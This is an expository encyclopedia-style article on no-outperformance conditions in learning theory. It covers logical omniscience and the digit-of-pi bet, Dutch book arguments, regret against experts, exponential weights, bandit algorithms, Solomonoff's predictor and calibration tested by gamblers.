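# Rationality relative to a hypothesis class: learners that no hypothesis in a given set outperforms

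## What it means not to be outperformed by a set of hypotheses

One way to define rationality in learning theory, decision theory and epistemology is to compare a learner with a set of rival hypotheses, each of which is a rule for making forecasts or choices. The learner counts as rational if no hypothesis in the set does better than the learner over a long series of forecasts or choices. The set is called the *hypothesis class*, and the requirement is called a *no-outperformance condition*. Such conditions suit agents who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, a group that includes every person and every computer. Older theories of rational belief and choice give these agents little guidance.

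### A bet on a digit of pi

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent with two options. The first pays the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The second pays 0.6 for certain. Mathematics alone settles which is better, but the calculation is hopeless in practice because 10^100 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As of 2023, they knew of no result showing whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps.

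Most people would take the 0.6. As far as anyone can work out, the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an option that pays 1 or 0 depending on the digit is worth 0.5. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, doesn't support this reasoning. In the theory, an agent gives each relevant claim a probability, weights the possible payoffs by those probabilities, and picks the option with the highest total. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 1. Then "the digit is 1" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So the agent must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is 0, parallel reasoning forces the probability down to zero. The first option is therefore worth exactly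 1 or exactly 0, and the only advice one can draw from the theory is to compute the digit and then choose.

Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It is sometimes harmless. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) gives the example of someone comparing two hypotheses about a coin after twenty tosses, where all the logical relations are obvious. But the assumption causes serious problems in planning tasks that nobody can solve exactly, or when the safety of a cryptographic method depends on unresolved mathematical questions. Oesterheld and colleagues add that it produces contradictions when an option's payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

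In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could be improved by making "allowances within it for the cost of thinking", but suspected, though he could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox. The passage is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

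### The Dutch book argument and its early weakenings

The obstacle to simply dropping the offending rule is an argument for the rules of probability that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In this argument, a degree of belief is a price. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.5 should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose an agent believes "the digit is 1" to degree 0.6 and "the digit is 0" to degree 0.5. A bookie sells this agent both tickets for a total of $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses ten cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that anyone whose prices break the probability rules is open to a Dutch book. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved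 independently in 1955, that with suitable restrictions on the bets, nobody whose prices obey the rules is open to one. The conclusion drawn is that a rational agent obeys the rules.

Suppose the single digit is in fact 1 and the agent believes this to degree 0.5. The bookie buys the ticket from the agent for 50 cents and collects $1. No other value of the digit is mathematically possible, so the agent loses in every possible case, and the theorem taken literally counts this as a Dutch book too. Something is clearly wrong here, because the bookie can deliberately arrange the loss only by knowing the digit. A bookie as ignorant as the agent would be as likely to sell the ticket as to buy it. Whether this is a Dutch book therefore depends on what "sure" means in "sure loss". If it covers only losses that someone could foresee from present knowledge, an agent at 0.5 faces none.

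The argument has two other gaps. An agent can refuse to bet, and prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bookie takes the wrong side. The versions with traders, described below, close both gaps by stipulating that the learner must trade at its stated prices and that the rival chooses the side.

I. J. Good had met the problem seventeen years before Savage. His example, in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), is the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. For betting purposes the natural probability is about one tenth, but the theory allows only 1 or 0. Good changed the axiom that equivalent propositions must have the same probability, so that it applies only once "you have seen" that they are equivalent. If a contradiction turns up later, it shows that the agent's beliefs are unreasonable *now*, but doesn't imply that they were unreasonable all along.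 Good thought the rest of the theory would stay much the same. He also saw practical uses for the change, since applied mathematicians and chess players often rely on a result merely because it is very likely.

Ian Hacking, replying to Savage in 1967, revised the Dutch book argument itself. In Pettigrew's restatement, a world is *personally possible* for someone who has not yet ruled it out by any means, including observation and reasoning. A set of bets shows that a person is irrational only if it loses money in every world that is personally possible for that person. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student facing Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true whatever p and q are. Before drawing up the four-row truth table, the student may reasonably be unsure of the formula. Once the student sees that it is true in all four rows, every world in which it is false is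 ruled out, and pricing a bet that pays $1 if the formula is true at less than $1 exposes the student to a Dutch book.

Both repairs permit a probability of 0.5 for the digit of pi, but they also permit 0.99. An agent who has ruled out neither value can assign 0.99 to "1" and 0.01 to "0", and no bookie can guarantee a profit from those prices. That agent will turn down the sure 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general point that if we enforce the rule about implications only once someone has proved the implication, we still have no account of what the probabilities should be before then. A limited agent needs a standard under which 0.99 is a mistake but the agent doesn't have to know the digit.

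### From one bet to a series

Suppose now that the bet comes up repeatedly. In each *round*, the learner sees some options, picks one, and receives a *reward*, here a number between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use a series in which the learner chooses in round t between a sure amount and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. Suppose the sure amount is always 0.6 and half of these digits are 1s, in no pattern that the learner can find. After 1,000 rounds, a rival that always takes the sure amount has 600, while a learner that starts each round convinced that the digit is a 1, and always bets on it, has about 500. The rival needs no knowledge of pi to get ahead, and its lead grows by about a tenth of a point per round. If the class includes this rival, a no-outperformance condition therefore rules out the learner that always bets on a 1, which neither Good's nor Hacking's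 repair could do.

A rival that predicted every digit correctly would do better still. It would take the digit whenever it is 1 and the sure 0.6 otherwise, for about 800 points in 1,000 rounds. If the class included this rival, the condition would be as useless to a limited agent as the instruction to compute the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues, like Garrabrant and colleagues before them, therefore usually admit only *efficiently computable* hypotheses, those that a computer can run within a stated time limit. If no method within the limit predicts the digits better than chance, no rival in the class can earn the 800 points, and the learner is at fault only if it falls short of 600. Restricting the class in this way makes the allowance Savage wanted for the effort of thinking, without requiring the learner to measure that effort.

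This requirement doesn't work for a single bet. Consider the two rivals "take the digit" and "take the 0.6". Both programs are so simple that no limit on running time excludes them. If the digit happens to be 1, "take the digit" beats everyone who took the 0.6. Requiring that no rival beat the learner on that one bet therefore means requiring the right answer, which again demands logical omniscience. Over a long series of bets, such luck has little effect on the average score. Even a program that stores the first 1,000 answers gains only about 200 points on the cautious learner before its list runs out, and after a million rounds that lead is 0.0002 per round.

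Judging a learner over a series of decisions leaves single decisions unsettled, as Oesterheld and colleagues openly acknowledge. In their view, no theory can specify the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the right odds for a bet with a colleague on one particular conjecture. Their learner must eventually bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, if those digits are unpredictable in the relevant sense, but it need not do so at first. A learner could therefore choose the digit over the sure 0.6 in a particular round and still satisfy the condition, provided it does not keep doing so. The condition thus does not capture the intuition that taking the 0.6 is plainly the rational choice on a single occasion, without any history.

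### The common form

No-outperformance conditions differ a good deal in detail, but one can describe any of them by answering five questions.

- What happens in a round? The learner may state a probability, choose an action, or post prices at which it will buy and sell. Some result then comes in. How much of it the learner sees matters: a weather forecaster who learns that it rained can work out how every other forecast would have done, while an agent who took the sure 0.6 may never learn what the digit would have paid.
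- Who is in the class? In principle any set will do. Oesterheld and colleagues mention all three-layer neural networks and all 8-megabyte programs as examples. A common choice is everything computable in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, or of the number of the round.
- How do we score a rival? One can add up its rewards, or its *losses*, a loss being a penalty for error. A common loss for forecasts is the squared distance from the outcome, so that a forecast of 0.7 for rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Other scores are the money a rival makes by betting, or the gap between what it promised and what it delivered.
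- What counts as better? A lead in the total is different from a lead in the average. A rival whose lead after T rounds is the square root of T pulls ahead forever, yet after a million rounds it is 1,000 points up, or 0.001 per round, and the average lead goes on shrinking toward zero.
- When does the guarantee hold? A finite-time guarantee puts a number on the shortfall after any given count of rounds. An *asymptotic* guarantee concerns only the limit: name any margin, however small, and from some round onward the learner's average shortfall stays below it. Which round that is, the guarantee leaves open, and it could lie beyond any practical horizon.

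Four kinds of rival, each a rule or program, recur in the literature. *Experts* recommend a forecast or action each round, and the learner must keep its regret (its total loss minus that of the best expert) small compared with the number of rounds, often with a bound that holds at every finite time. *Gamblers* start with a fixed stake and bet against the learner's probabilities without ever going into debt, and the forecasts fail if the wealth of some gambler in the set grows without limit. *Traders* buy and sell bets at the learner's stated probabilities, and the learner fails if any efficiently computable trader exploits it, gaining without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. *Bidders* recommend an action and promise a reward for taking it. The learner's own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards in the long-run average, and it may keep rejecting a bidder that promises more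 than the learner expects only if tests have shown the promises to be too high.

The trader version is the closest to the old Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a weaker form of that argument, in which the learner needs protection only from betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can produce. The learner need not guard against a bookie who wins by knowing a remote digit of pi, but it must still guard against many who have no such knowledge. Suppose a learner keeps pricing at 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the nth decimal digit of pi is a 7, for one large n after another, while about a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader who sells the learner a ticket each time makes about ten cents per round on average without computing any digits. If late digits are indeed hard to predict, the trader condition requires the learner's probability to settle near 10%, a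 figure that Good's 1950 axiom allowed but did not require. The condition guarantees this only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on how fast the learner gets there are poor, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

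## Experts: keeping regret small

Experts are the oldest of the four kinds of rival. In each round, every expert announces a forecast, and the learner sees them all before announcing its own. The outcome is then revealed, and each forecast incurs a loss between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the expert who turned out to be best. If the learner has lost 240 points in 1,000 rounds and the best expert has lost 210, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per round.

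The definition of regret does not depend on how the outcomes are generated. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, allow any mechanism, including a random process, a fixed rule, or an opponent who reacts to the learner's forecasts. Without a probability model, the learner has no expected error to minimize, so its performance can only be judged against that of experts on the same outcomes.

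The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player of a repeated game can drive regret per round to zero whatever the other player does. A learner is *Hannan consistent* if it achieves this with probability 1 on every sequence of outcomes. Regret per round may also end up below zero if the learner beats every expert. Regret that grows like the square root of T meets this condition. Hannan forecast weather for the army during the Second World War. In an interview with Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), *A Conversation with James Hannan*, he recalled searching past records for days like the present one and forecasting whatever had usually followed. His interviewers suspect that people didn't understand the 1957 paper because its style and notation were cryptic. Computer scientists rediscovered its results in the 1990s, and the name "Hannan consistency" may date only from 2001.

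### Why the learner has to hedge

Suppose that each forecast must be 0 or 1 and that a wrong one loses a point. The class contains only two experts, "always 0" and "always 1". A deterministic learner chooses each forecast by a fixed rule from what it has seen, so some sequence of outcomes makes every forecast wrong. After T rounds of that sequence, the learner has made T errors. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the two experts have made T errors between them, and the better one has made at most T/2. For every deterministic learner, there is therefore a sequence on which its regret is at least half a point per round, however many rounds are played.

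The learner can do better by hedging. One way is to choose at random, so that the opponent may know the learner's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Another is to forecast a number between 0 and 1, with the loss being the distance from the outcome. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3, which is also the chance of error for a learner that says "1" with probability 0.7, so the same mathematics covers both methods. (Whether rationality can require an agent to randomize is disputed, as discussed in the section on untaken actions.) With these two experts and 100 rounds, the deterministic learner's regret can reach 50. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a hedging learner can hold its regret to 5 on every sequence, and that no learner can guarantee less than about 3.5.

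The learner must still decide how much to trust each expert. Always following the expert with the smallest total loss so far fails when the leader keeps changing. Suppose expert A's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and expert B's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onward, whichever expert is leading at the start of a round loses 1 in that round. Over T rounds, the learner loses nearly T, while each expert loses about T/2.

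Hannan's remedy was to add random noise to each expert's total before picking the leader. The noise doesn't change the choice when one expert is far ahead, but when two are nearly level it makes the choice close to a coin toss, which an opponent can't exploit. With N experts, T rounds and noise drawn uniformly between 0 and √(TN), the expected regret is at most 2√(TN), or about 253 for 16 experts and 1,000 rounds.

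### Exponential weights

A learner can do much better than 253, using a method that grew out of an easier problem. Suppose that one of the N experts never errs, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner follows the majority of the experts that have not yet erred. Each time it errs, it eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is four for 16 experts. If no expert is perfect, this rule eventually eliminates everyone. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, from around 1990, therefore reduces the weight of an expert that errs instead of eliminating it. If each error halves an expert's weight, the learner makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus 2.4 log₂ N. Milder penalties bring the factor down toward 2. The two constant experts show that a deterministic learner can't get the factor below 2.

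*Exponential weights* combines the same idea with hedging. Freund and Schapire's version goes by the name Hedge. The steps are:

1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide each weight by the total of all the weights to get that expert's share. Forecast the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by share. Where forecasts can't be averaged, follow one expert drawn at random, with the shares as probabilities.
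3. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). Here η, the *learning rate*, is a positive number chosen beforehand.

An expert whose losses so far add up to L thus has weight e^(−ηL). For example, suppose three experts forecast rain (1) or dry weather (0). A always forecasts rain, B always forecasts dry weather, and C forecasts the previous day's weather. With η = 0.693, a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. The day before the first round is dry, and the next three days are rainy, rainy and dry.

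| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Forecasts of A, B, C | Learner's forecast | Outcome | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

The learner has lost 1.77 points, A has lost 1, and B and C have lost 2 each, so the regret is 0.77. Two wet days had led the learner to rely heavily on A, which increased its loss on the third day.

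The proof that regret stays small, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give in a page, works by bounding the total weight W from both sides. Let L be the learner's total loss after T rounds and L* the best expert's. Since W includes the best expert's weight, it can't be smaller than that:

W ≥ e^(−ηL*).

On the other hand, W shrinks whenever the learner does badly. Each round multiplies W by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by share. If the experts' losses in that round lie between 0 and 1 and have the weighted average m, then by an inequality due to Hoeffding this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). The learner's own loss is at most m, as long as the loss function is *convex*, which means that an averaged forecast never costs more than the average of the separate costs. (A learner that draws an expert at random has an expected loss of exactly m.) W starts at N, so after T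 rounds

W ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Combining the two bounds, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A higher learning rate shrinks the first term, because the learner finds the good experts faster, but it increases the second, because the learner overreacts more to single rounds. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2).

For 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, this sets η at about 0.15 and the bound at about 37 points, or 0.037 per round. With 100,000 rounds, the bound is 372 points, or 0.0037 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. Having a million experts instead of 16 would raise the bound for 1,000 rounds from 37 to 83 points.

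This makes it cheap to demand more of the learner. Regret compares the learner with the one expert that is best over the whole period, which is a weak standard if A is good in summer and B in winter. But one can add to the class every rule that follows one of the 16 experts and switches to another up to five times. There are about 10^20 such rules for 1,000 rounds, and the bound is still only about 152. Such a learner need not keep 10^20 separate weights, because efficient shortcuts exist for this class. (*Swap regret*, a stricter comparison of another kind, belongs with games between learners.)

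In general, no method can beat the bound of √(T ln N / 2). Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and the experts guess at random. Every learner then loses half a point per round on average, but the luckiest of the N experts loses less, and its expected lead over the learner approaches √(T ln N / 2) as N and T grow. With 16 experts and 1,000 tosses, the lead averages about 28 points, so a good part of the 37-point bound allows for luck that no learner could have copied.

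The bound of 37 assumes that the learner knows T, which it needs to set η. If it doesn't know T, it can use √(8 ln N / t) in round t, which at worst roughly doubles the bound, to 75, and makes the learner Hannan consistent. If the learner draws experts at random, the bound of 37 applies to its expected regret, and its actual regret stays below about 85 with 99% probability. The bound improves if the best expert is very good. For example, if the learner knows in advance that the best of the 16 experts will lose only 10 points in total, it can keep its regret to about 10.

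### Infinitely many experts

An infinite list of experts can't all start with the same weight, since the total would be infinite. The learner can instead give expert i a starting weight wᵢ, choosing the weights so that they add up to 1. The proof goes through almost unchanged. W now starts at 1, expert i's weight after T rounds is wᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total loss, and the learner's regret against expert i is at most

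ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηT/8.

With 16 experts of weight 1/16 each, this is the earlier bound again.

For an infinite list one could take wᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)), that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With η = √(8/T) and a million rounds, the learner ends up at most 600 points behind the first expert and at most about 10,100 behind the millionth, or 0.01 per round. As T grows, regret per round goes to zero against every expert on the list. But the speed depends on the expert's weight, and at any given time some expert far down the list may be well ahead. The guarantee for a finite class covers all its members by a given date, and this one doesn't. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal in practice, although it makes no difference to the limit. (Some infinite classes have enough structure to allow a uniform bound without weights, as the section on choosing the class explains.)

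### Logarithmic loss and Bayesian mixtures

When forecasts are probabilities, regret need not grow at all under the *logarithmic loss*, which is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an outcome given probability 0 occurs. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a forecaster's total loss is ln(1/P), where P is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive outcomes, which is its probability for the whole sequence.

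Now run exponential weights with η = 1. After each round the learner multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−ln(1/p)), which is just p. That is Bayes's rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis, and the learner's forecast is the *Bayesian mixture* of the experts. Its probability for a whole sequence is the weighted sum w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, where Pᵢ is expert i's probability for that sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term wₖPₖ. Taking logarithms gives

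learner's loss ≤ expert k's loss + ln(1/wₖ).

The proof is one line long, and the bound doesn't depend on T. With 16 equally weighted experts, the learner never falls more than 2.77 points behind the best of them, however many rounds the series lasts. The same result holds for betting. Someone who divides a stake among the experts in proportion to their weights, and lets each bet its portion, will always have at least the fraction wₖ of what expert k would have after betting the whole stake.

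In the usual Bayesian reading, wₖ is the learner's initial degree of belief that hypothesis k is true. The bound doesn't depend on this interpretation. It holds on every sequence, including those that none of the hypotheses describes, which is why Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid the word "prior". This improves on justifications of Bayesian learning that assume the true hypothesis is in the class, but the bound only guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the best expert, which may itself predict badly. For example, if two equally weighted experts always give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it rains on 600 days out of 1,000, the first expert loses 984 points and the mixture loses 985, which is within the bound. A forecaster who said 0.5 every day would have lost 693.

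A richer class fixes this by treating every constant forecast between 0 and 1 as an expert, with the starting weight spread evenly over them. The mixture then reduces to Laplace's rule, which forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Its regret against the best constant forecast is at most ln(T + 1), which is 6.9 points for 1,000 days. The best constant in the example is 0.6, with a loss of 673, so Laplace's rule loses no more than 680. The regret now grows with T, but very slowly. Putting somewhat more starting weight near 0 and 1 roughly halves the growth rate, and no method can reduce the worst-case regret by more than a fraction of a point beyond that.

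### All computable predictors

At about the time of Hannan's work, Ray Solomonoff had the idea of treating all inductive reasoning as the prediction of a sequence. His predictor is a Bayesian mixture over every computable predictor, meaning every rule for assigning probabilities to the next symbol that a computer program can carry out. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be listed, so each can be given a positive starting weight. A program k bits long gets the weight 2^(−k), under a coding that keeps the total from exceeding 1. Shorter programs get more weight, which makes the preference for simple hypotheses precise.

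By the mixture bound, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most k ln 2 points more than any predictor in the class, where k is the length in bits of that predictor's program. This is about 0.69 points per bit. If a 1,000-bit program computes the binary digits of pi, the expert that runs it predicts every digit with certainty and loses nothing. Solomonoff's predictor then loses at most 693 points over the entire infinite sequence, so it must eventually predict the digits with near certainty too.

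However, no program can compute this predictor. Suppose a program did compute the learner's probabilities. A second program could run the first and output, in each round, whichever of 0 and 1 the learner gives the lower probability. The learner would lose at least ln 2, or about 0.69 points, every round. This sequence is computable, so the class includes an expert that predicts each symbol with certainty by running the second program. The learner's regret against that expert would grow without limit, which contradicts the bound. The same construction worked against the deterministic learner, and hedging does not help here because the expert predicts the whole sequence correctly.

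The usual version of the predictor also admits hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, and a program can then approximate the mixture in the same way. But the argument above applies to any class of this kind, so a learner that is itself a program can't keep its regret small against all programs. The class has to be smaller for the limited agents of the previous section, who can't compute a remote digit of pi.

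### When the learner sees only the result of its own action

So far the learner could always work out how every expert did. When the learner chooses actions, it often can't. The agent who takes the sure 0.6, for example, never sees the digit. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, model this as a gambler choosing among K slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine has a sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, fixed before play begins but otherwise arbitrary. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees only that machine's reward. Regret is now the total reward of the best rival minus the learner's own.

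Exponential weights needs a score for every action in every round, so the learner has to estimate the scores it didn't see. In Exp3, the paper's simplest algorithm, the estimate for the chosen action is its reward divided by the probability with which the learner chose it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. For example, if the learner picks an action with probability 0.1 and its reward is 0.6, the estimate is 6. Nine times out of ten the learner would pick something else and the estimate would be 0, so the estimate averages 0.6, the correct value. The learner also makes a small fraction γ of its choices evenly among all K actions, to keep the probabilities from getting too close to zero. Without these trials it could miss an action that starts badly and improves later.

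*Exp4* extends this method to experts. Each expert recommends an action, or more generally a probability for each action, and the learner keeps a weight for each expert. A round has four steps:

1. Average the experts' recommendations, weighted by their shares, and mix in the fraction γ of even choice. This gives a probability for each action.
2. Draw an action with these probabilities and collect its reward.
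3. Estimate the rewards of all K actions as in Exp3.
4. Credit each expert with the estimated reward of what it recommended, and multiply its weight by e^(γ × credit / K).

If γ is well chosen and the class includes an expert that recommends all actions equally, Exp4's expected regret against the best of N experts is at most about 2.63√(TK ln N). Running Exp3 with the experts in place of the slot machines would make the regret grow with √N instead of √(ln N). Exp4 avoids this because a single observed reward is evidence about every expert that favored the action. Its regret can therefore stay small even with a million experts, if they choose among only a few actions.

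In the repeated bet on digits of pi, which has two actions, the Exp4 bound for 16 experts and 100,000 rounds is about 1,960 points, or 0.02 per round, compared with 372 points with full feedback. The Exp4 bound may be loose, so the ratio of the two bounds doesn't show exactly how much the missing feedback increases regret, but some increase is certainly unavoidable. Auer and colleagues prove that for every method and every number of rounds T ≥ K, some assignment of rewards makes the expected regret against the best single action at least √(KT)/20. With full feedback, the bound grows only with √(ln K). Going from two actions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the full-feedback bound by about 3, and the lower bound without full feedback by about 22. Without full feedback, the learner has to keep trying actions that look inferior, and what it learns from them is noisy.

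The noise also makes individual runs less reliable than the average suggests. According to Auer and colleagues, Exp3's regret in a single run might be as large as T^(3/4), which is over 5,600 points for 100,000 rounds. They correct this by adding a margin for uncertainty to the estimates. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) does the same for experts with Exp4.P, whose regret bound holds with high probability, not just on average.

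McMahan and Streeter, in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, point out that Exp4's bound is good when there are few actions and many experts, but poor in the opposite case. If two experts each recommend one of 1,000 actions, the learner has at most two actions to consider in any round, yet the bound depends on all 1,000. Their algorithm improves on this bound. The list of experts can be infinite here too. Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, build on a variant of Exp4.P and obtain, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, a regret of i*·K + √(KT), where i* is the best expert's position on the list. As with starting weights, the bound is larger when the best expert comes later on the list, but the term that depends on its position does not grow with √T.

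## Statistical tests: forecasts that no gambler in a set can beat

A learner can keep its regret small and still state probabilities that are wrong. For example, the mixture of two constant experts in the previous section soon settles near a 0.9 probability of rain if the rainy days are spread evenly, although it rains on only 600 of the 1,000 days. Anyone who kept a record could see that these forecasts were too high, even without a better theory of the weather.

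Forecasts are *calibrated* if such a record shows no mismatch. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the standard definition, under which 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. People often fall far short. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts. The optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, and 15% came true. The pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, and 12% came true.

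Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day correctly. Enlarging the class of tests strengthens the requirement, and a large class can be conveniently described by representing each test as a gambler.

### A test as a gambler

In each round, the learner announces a probability p of rain. A gambler then chooses a stake s, which is positive for a bet on rain and negative for a bet against it. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and the gambler gains s(y − p), as if they had bought s tickets at price p that each pay 1 if it rains. The gambler starts with capital 1 and may never make a bet that could put them in debt.

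Suppose the learner forecasts a 0.9 probability of rain on each of 1,000 days, and a gambler always stakes a tenth of the current capital against rain. A dry day increases the capital by 9%, and a rainy day reduces it by 1%. With 400 dry days and 600 rainy ones, the gambler ends up with more than two trillion times the starting capital. If it had rained on 900 days, as the forecasts implied, the gambler would have ended up with about 0.65 times the starting capital.

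Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, explain why a gambler's capital is a good measure of evidence against the forecasts. If the learner's probabilities are the true ones, no gambler has more than a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100. Conversely, for any set of outcome sequences to which the learner gives a total probability below 1%, some gambler will multiply the capital more than a hundredfold whenever the actual sequence falls in that set. A conventional statistical test rejects a theory when something happens that the theory makes very improbable, so for every such test there is a gambler who multiplies the capital by a large factor whenever the test rejects.

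To test calibration near 0.3, a gambler bets only when the forecast falls in a narrow range around 0.3. Suppose this gambler always stakes a fraction ε of the capital on rain. Each bet multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(y − p). For ε up to ½, the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² then implies that after n such bets

ln(capital) ≥ ε × (number of rainy days − sum of the forecasts) − ε²n.

If the capital never exceeds C, the frequency of rain on those days exceeds the average forecast by at most (ln C)/(εn) + ε. The first term goes to zero as n grows, and the second can be made as small as we like if the class includes gamblers with arbitrarily small ε. A gambler who bets against rain in the same range similarly bounds how far the frequency can fall below the average forecast. So the learner is calibrated if the capital of every gambler in the class stays bounded.

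### Why a deterministic learner fails

The learner can't meet this condition for every class. Dawid proved that a *coherent* Bayesian, whose forecasts all follow by Bayes's rule from one prior distribution over sequences, is certain in advance that those forecasts will be calibrated. If they turn out not to be, the Bayesian can't correct for it without giving up the prior. Only a prior that was calibrated on every possible sequence would avoid this conflict, and Dawid doubted that one existed but didn't rule it out.

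*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows in one page that no learner can guarantee calibrated forecasts if the chance of rain can depend on the forecast. Suppose it rains with probability x + ½ after a forecast x of up to ½, and with probability 1 − x after a higher forecast. The chance of rain is then 80% after a forecast of 0.3, and 30% after a forecast of 0.7. No forecast equals the chance that follows it, so if the learner keeps using a value, the frequency of rain on those days will differ from that value. The error can be tiny, however. A learner who forecasts 0.501 every day is off by only 0.002, since the chance of rain is then 0.499.

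Dawid's reply contained a harsher sequence, which Vovk and colleagues restate. In this sequence, it rains when, and only when, the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is therefore too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. The same construction defeated the deterministic learner with two experts. It works against any learner, Bayesian or not, whose forecasts follow a fixed rule.

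*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) proves that, for every forecasting system, the sequences on which it is calibrated are topologically rare. A Bayesian can still be certain of being calibrated, but that certainty comes entirely from the prior, under which a topologically typical set of sequences can have probability zero.

### Randomized forecasts

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a learner can defeat Dawid's plan by drawing its forecasts at random, provided that Nature (the opponent who picks the outcomes) chooses each outcome before seeing the draw. Consider a learner that forecasts a 0.49 or 0.51 chance of rain, each with equal probability. To carry out the plan, Nature would have to make it rain on exactly the 0.49 days, but it doesn't know which days those are. If it rains half the time, it will rain on about half of the 0.49 days and half of the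 0.51 days, so both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If Nature makes it rain more often, the learner can raise its forecasts.

The later survey by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof that some randomized strategy always works. The proof fixes the number of rounds and restricts the forecasts to multiples of 1/k, so the learner and Nature play a finite game in which Nature's payoff is the learner's calibration error. If Nature had to announce its strategy, including any randomization, before play, the learner could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over many rounds, its forecasts would then be off by no more than about 1/k. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the same whichever side announces its randomized strategy first. The learner therefore has a strategy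 that does as well in expectation without any announcement. The proof shows only that this strategy exists. For T rounds, the strategy mixes up to (k + 1)^(2^T − 1) deterministic plans, but practical algorithms are also available.

This strategy requires no knowledge of the weather, so good calibration is weaker evidence that a forecaster has any. A theorem of Alvaro Sandroni's, also covered in the survey, extends this point well beyond calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and has at least a 95% chance of accepting a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with 95% probability on every sequence. This is useful for a no-outperformance condition, which the learner is supposed to satisfy without assumptions about the world, but it also means that passing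 such a test doesn't show that a forecaster understands the weather.

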